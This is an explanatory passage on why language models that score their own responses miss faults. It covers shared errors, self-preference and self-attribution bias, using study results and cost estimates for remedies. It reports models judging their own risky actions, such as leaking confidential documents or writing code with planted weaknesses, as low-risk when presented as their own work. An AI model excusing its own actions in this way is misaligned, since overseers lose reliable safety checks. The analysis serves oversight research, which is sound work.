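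The studies by Kadavath, Cheng and Yeom and their colleagues didn't test sensibleness, interestingness or safety, so they can't replace the AUROC figures missing from the LaMDA paper. Evaluating LaMDA's scores properly would require sampling several responses to each message, having people label them all, and calculating AUROC within each message for each attribute. Safety would need the most labels because unsafe responses are rare. If a filter catches 80% of unsafe responses, a test with 120 of them would estimate that rate with a standard error of about 4 points. With 10, the standard error would be about 13 points, too large to tell a good filter from a mediocre one.

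## Why a model can overlook faults in its own responses

A model that scores its own responses can overlook a fault because of a shared error, which is a mistake it makes in both roles. If it treats a false claim as true when generating a response, it will probably do the same when scoring it. The model may also have a self-preference, rating its own responses above equally good ones from elsewhere. It may also show self-attribution bias, rating a response more favourably when the conversation presents that response as its own. These three problems need different remedies.

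### Telling the causes apart

Developers can separate the causes by changing one thing about a faulty response at a time and scoring it again.

| Cause | What to change | What to keep the same |
|---|---|---|
| Self-attribution bias | Move the response from the model's own turn to a new conversation, where the user presents it | Every word of the response |
| Self-preference | Use a response by another model | The fault, the overall quality and the new conversation |
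| Shared error | Use a fault that the model wouldn't make itself | The seriousness of the fault and the new conversation |

In each row, a drop in the score suggests that the cause is present. Suppose a model gives its own false claim a sensibleness score of 0.90 when the claim appears in its own turn and 0.80 when it appears in a new conversation. It gives 0.75 to the same claim in another model's words, and 0.30 to an equally false claim that it would never make. Self-attribution then adds 0.10 to the score, self-preference adds 0.05, and the shared error adds 0.45. The remaining 0.30 reflects the model's general weakness at judging such claims. A real test would average over many responses, because a single score also varies with wording.

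LaMDA's scoring could have missed its false claim about Rosalie Gascoigne and Miró for any of these reasons. If LaMDA had also approved the claim when someone else made it, the most likely explanation would be an error shared by its generation and scoring.

### Shared errors

Suppose a model writes 100 unsafe responses, and two checks each miss 20% of them. If the checks err independently, the second catches 16 of the 20 that the first misses, and 4 get through. If the second check misses the same responses as the first, all 20 get through.

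Most pairs of checks probably fall between these extremes. A measure called κ (kappa) shows where:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

Two independent checks would agree on 68 of the 100 responses, because both would catch 64 (0.8²) and both would miss 4 (0.2²). If they actually agree on 84, then κ = (0.84 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.5. When each check misses a share m, the share that both miss is

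m² + κ × m(1 − m).

With m = 0.2 and κ = 0.5, this comes to 12 of the 100 responses, three times as many as with independent checks.

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) extended this measure to multiple-choice questions, where two models can both be wrong but choose different answers. They compared 130 language models with others of similar accuracy from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even after allowing for chance agreement.

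Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found the same trend. They also measured how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. On one set of questions, answered by 71 models, this happened 60% of the time, whereas choosing randomly among the wrong answers would have produced a match a third of the time. On another set, answered by 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company made somewhat more similar errors, but models from different companies also matched well above chance.

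Answering multiple-choice questions is very different from judging whether a response is sensible. A third test by Kim and colleagues is closer to that task. In it, 20 models rated how well CVs fitted job descriptions, and the researchers compared some of these ratings with human ones. The errors of two models of average accuracy from different companies had a correlation of about 0.65. Some of this correlation may come from mistakes in the human ratings, which make both models look wrong in the same direction.

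Shared errors distort judging even when the judge cannot favour any model. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key for the others, so the judge never read another model's response. Each judge still overstated the accuracy of models less accurate than itself, because it counted a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. It also understated the accuracy of better models, because it counted their right answers as wrong on questions it had got wrong itself.

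Goel and colleagues found a similar effect when judges did read the responses. Nine judges marked free-text answers by 39 models as right or wrong without seeing the answer key. One judge, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, accepted 71% of the answers by a much smaller Qwen model and 67% of those by a Llama model, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%). Across all nine judges, models whose mistakes were more like the judge's received higher marks. The correlation remained between 0.35 and 0.65 after the researchers controlled for accuracy. They caution that this doesn't prove that similarity caused the higher marks.

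These results compare different models. A model that scores its own responses uses the same weights in both roles, so its errors in the two roles are probably at least as similar as those of two different models. Self-scoring is best suited to catching mistakes that occur by chance in sampling. If a model answers a question correctly in 90% of samples, its discriminator has a good chance of rejecting the other 10%, but if it gives the same false answer in 95% of samples, the discriminator will probably approve it. Sampling the answer repeatedly therefore helps to identify errors that the two roles share, and it needs no human labels.

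### Self-preference

A strong model may choose its own response most of the time because that response is better, so researchers need to know how good the responses are before they can measure self-preference.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tried to remove this advantage by comparing only responses of about equal quality. Twenty models answered 100 questions, and two other models scored the answers out of 10. Each of the twenty then chose between its own answer and another scored within 0.25 points of it. The researchers showed it each pair in both orders and counted a preference only if it chose its own answer both times. They then subtracted a baseline, which was the rate at which the model chose a designated answer in both orders when both answers came from other models.

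Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured those of others, and three had scores near zero. LongCat-Flash-Chat, from the Chinese company Meituan, chose its own answer in 74% of pairs, against a baseline of 43%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own in 19%, against a baseline of 42%. Developers therefore can't assume that a model's self-scores are too high without testing that model.

This method has two weaknesses. First, the two scoring models' ratings had a correlation of only 0.66, so some of the "equal" pairs may have differed in quality. Second, Yang and colleagues intend the baseline to remove general preferences, such as a preference for a certain style, but it can't fully remove them because it averages over responses by many other models. If a judge gives bulleted lists higher scores and also writes a lot of them, it will seem to favor its own responses, even though it would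 score another model's lists just as highly.

*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026), by Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, raises a broader doubt about how researchers measure self-preference. Many studies count how often a judge votes for its own response when that response is worse. However, these cases come from questions that the judge found hard, so it may be voting almost at random. To check this, the researchers replaced the judge's response with another model's response that was also worse than the alternative. Self-preference is then

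P(judge votes for its own worse response) − P(judge votes for another model's worse response).

They applied this test to 37,448 comparisons from reproductions of four earlier studies. On average, the new baseline accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and about half the results were no longer statistically significant.

The remaining self-preference varied. On multiple-choice questions from MMLU, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 62%, compared with about 43% for other models' wrong answers. This is a self-preference of 19 points, but it comes from only 50 questions. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model gave its own wrong answers an average of 36%, almost the same as it gave other models' wrong answers. When GPT-4 compared news summaries, it favoured worse summaries by other models more than worse summaries of its own.

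A shared error could explain part of this remainder. Suppose the right answer is A, the judge mistakenly answers B, and another model answers C. The judge may prefer B to A and A to C because it treats B as correct, whichever model gave that answer. Roytburg and colleagues therefore repeated the test using only responses that gave the same wrong answer as the judge. The results were consistent with the main ones but less precise, so shared errors probably don't account for the whole remainder.

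*CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2026), a safety test of how seven chatbots handle conversations that involve risks to children, also found a modest effect. Three of the chatbots also served as judges. Failure rates showed no strong pattern of judges favouring their own family of models. But a regression that allowed for each judge's strictness and each chatbot's overall quality found that a judge's odds of marking a response unacceptable were about 30% lower if the response came from its own family (coefficient −0.350; e^−0.35 ≈ 0.70). A response that otherwise had a 30% chance of failing would have about a 23% chance. This leniency didn't change the ranking of the chatbots.

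For LaMDA, self-preference would affect filtering more than ranking. LaMDA wrote all of its candidates, so adding the same bonus to each score would leave their order unchanged. But if the bonus raised every safety score by 0.05, a candidate that should have scored 0.87 would pass a threshold of 0.90.

Ranking would suffer if the bonus a model gives its own responses varied between candidates. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research which found that models give higher ratings to text they find more predictable, and that their own text tends to be predictable to them. A discriminator with this bias would favour the most likely candidates, which would bring back some of the dullness of Meena's likelihood ranking.

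### Self-attribution bias

Khullar and colleagues kept the response the same and changed only where the judge encountered it. They had ten models, all released by August 2025, rate responses in three formats:

- In a new conversation, the user presents the response and asks for a rating.
- In the same turn, the model writes the response and immediately rates it.
- In a later turn, the response appears as something the model wrote earlier, and the user then asks for a rating.

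The material included software fixes, code with planted security weaknesses, and tasks in which a model handles email or uses a computer. The models rated the correctness or risk of each response on a ten-point scale. Every model rated responses presented as its own more favourably in at least some of the tests.

The software fixes provide the best evidence about accuracy, because tests show whether a fix works. For fixes written and rated by GPT-5, AUROC was 0.99 in a new conversation, 0.89 in the same turn and 0.92 in a later turn. Ratings of failed fixes rose more than ratings of successful ones, which made the two harder to tell apart.

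A fall in AUROC from 0.99 to 0.89 would seriously weaken a filter. Suppose the scores of good and bad responses each follow a normal distribution with the same spread, and developers set a threshold that rejects 5% of good responses. At 0.99, the filter would catch 95% of bad responses. At 0.92 it would catch about 63%, and at 0.89 about 54%.

The bias also affected judgments of risk. In one test, models were five times as likely to approve code containing a planted weakness when it appeared as their own work. In some cases, Claude Opus 4 gave a leak of confidential documents a risk rating of 9 or 10 in a new conversation and 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Large changes toward caution were five to ten times less common.

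Stating who wrote the response had little effect. In a new conversation, each model's average ratings typically differed by no more than half a point whether the request said that the model itself or another model had written the code. The bias therefore seems to depend on where the response appears in the conversation, and telling a model in its own turn to imagine that someone else wrote the response may not remove it.

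Longer reasoning didn't reliably help either. Khullar and colleagues varied how much Claude Sonnet 4 could reason before it rated code for harm, and found no consistent reduction in the bias. Roytburg and colleagues found that reasoning before the verdict reduced self-preference in some models but seemed to increase it in the Qwen models.

The bias was usually strongest when the model had actually written the response. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's fixes in the same formats, as though they were its own, AUROC stayed at 0.99, so wording alone can't explain GPT-5's results. In some computer tasks, however, models also became more lenient toward actions they hadn't taken.

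The tests were fairly simple, and the AUROC figures come from one generator on one kind of task. Khullar and colleagues didn't test long conversations, and the bias was weaker and less consistent when models judged answers to ordinary questions.

### What this means for a cached score

LaMDA saves computation when scoring by adding a tag directly after the response and reusing the model's cache. This closely resembles the same-turn format, in which GPT-5's AUROC was lowest. Khullar and colleagues note that developers may choose such formats to share a cache, but expect the ratings to be less reliable as a result. OpenAI's confessions also follow the model's own answer, so they could have the same problem.

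However, Khullar and colleagues asked finished chatbots for ratings, whereas LaMDA's developers trained its discriminator on human ratings of LaMDA's responses. In principle, this training can correct the bias. Suppose self-attribution adds 1 to the log-odds of a good rating, so that responses with a true 50% chance of being good get a score of 73%. Human raters will label half of these responses as bad, and the average training update will lower the score until it reaches 50%.

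Subtracting the same amount from all of GPT-5's scores would not be enough to correct them, because AUROC would stay at 0.89. To restore the correct order of the scores, training would have to lower those of bad responses more than those of good ones. This would work only if the model's hidden states after the response still contained enough information to distinguish bad responses from good ones.

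LaSeR provides some indirect evidence that a trained score can be useful even in the position where prompted ratings were biased. It reads the score immediately after the model's own solution. After training on correctness labels, one model was slightly better at judging its own solutions than a separate reward model of the same size. But the comparison didn't include the same score read in a new conversation, so some bias may have remained.

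Researchers could test this directly by training two discriminators on the same human labels. One would score each response in the conversation where the model wrote it, and the other would score the same text in a new conversation. Researchers would then compare the discriminators' AUROC on fresh responses from the final generator. If the two performed equally well, training would have removed the practical disadvantage of scoring in the original conversation.

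The responses would need to be newly generated because fine-tuning changes the generator. A correction learned from an earlier version's responses might not fully suit the final version's responses.

### What the remedies cost

The token counts below use the earlier example of a 500-token conversation with sixteen candidates of 20 tokens each. Generating and scoring the candidates with a shared cache takes 884 tokens.

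| Remedy | Causes it addresses | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| New conversation, same model | Self-attribution bias | About 820 tokens for all candidates, or 521 for one safety check of the winner |
| Separate classifier | Self-attribution bias and self-preference; shared errors only where its mistakes differ | 820 tokens with its own cache, at a cost per token that depends on its size |
| Tests on the model's own output | Measures all three | Outside labels, except when testing for a change in scores |
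| Human audits of passed responses | Any fault that people can recognise | About $2.50 to $3.75 per response |

Scoring responses in a new conversation is the simplest remedy for self-attribution bias, and the AUROC results support it directly. Scoring every candidate again this way nearly doubles the number of tokens processed. Ranking candidates with the cached scores and checking only the winner in a new conversation would add about 59%. If the winner fails, checking the runner-up takes only about 21 more tokens, because the new conversation has its own cache. The system can also reduce the delay by processing the conversation for this check while the model is still writing.

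Scoring a response in a new conversation can't remove errors that generation and scoring share, or a preference for familiar text, because the same weights still produce the score. A discriminator trained only on tags that directly follow the model's response may also score inaccurately in this format, so its training should include it.

Developers can train a separate classifier, from a different model family, on human labels. A small enough classifier can even need less computation than LaMDA's cached tags. But results from Goel and colleagues and from Kim and colleagues suggest that a different developer's model will still share many errors with the generator, especially if both models are highly capable. A classifier trained on the same human labels as the generator would also learn the same gaps.

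A second check can catch more of the first check's misses if its errors are independent, even if it is less accurate overall. Suppose the first check misses 20 of 100 unsafe responses. A second check that also misses 20%, with κ = 0.5 between the two checks' errors, would leave 12 undetected. A check that misses 30% but errs independently would leave 6. Developers should therefore choose a second check by how many of the first check's misses it catches.

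A second filter also rejects more good responses. If each filter wrongly rejects 5% of them and the mistakes are independent, together they reject almost 10%. This may be acceptable for safety, but a chatbot that often has to discard all its candidates will need to generate more samples or use stock replies more often.

Another option is a panel of judges. The three judges in *CAREBench* agreed with parents' labels about as well as a second parent did, with a kappa of 0.55 against 0.52. However, this required running three large models on each response and including examples of human labels in the prompt. Giving the judges equal weight lowered kappa to 0.50, so adding judges doesn't guarantee better scores.

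A discriminator can do well on a fixed set of responses and still fail in use. A developer who tested only on code from another model would have measured an AUROC of 0.99 and missed the fall to 0.89 on the model's own code. Developers should therefore test on responses from the current generator, in the format the running system uses, and repeat the test whenever they retrain the model.

Developers can do part of this test without labels by scoring the same thousand responses in their original place and in new conversations, then comparing the averages. A large difference would reveal self-attribution bias, but developers need labels to find out which scores are more accurate. Kim and colleagues recommend measuring errors against known answers for each combination of judge and model, because a judge can be accurate for one model's responses and too generous to another's. A program can often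 provide these answers cheaply for code and mathematics, but people usually have to judge sensibleness and safety.

Human auditors can find errors that the model overlooks in every format. Yang and colleagues estimate that labelling 2,000 responses would cost $5,000 to $7,500, with three people each spending two to three minutes on every response at $25 an hour. Having their two scoring models rate the same responses cost $78. These models are useful for screening, but they may share errors with the model under test.

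Auditing responses on which two automated checks disagree efficiently finds mistakes made by one check. It can't reveal faults that both miss, so an audit also needs a random sample of responses that passed both. If 2.8% of passed responses are unsafe, as in the earlier filter example, a random sample of 2,000 would contain about 56 unsafe ones and estimate the rate with a standard error of 0.4 percentage points.

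Rare faults are much more expensive to find. If one passed response in 10,000 is dangerous, auditors would need to read about 30,000 random responses for a 95% chance of seeing at least one, which would cost $75,000 to $112,500 at the same rates. Developers can reduce the cost by sampling more heavily from sensitive topics, but they need some idea of where the model is likely to fail. Only a random sample can check topics they haven't thought of.
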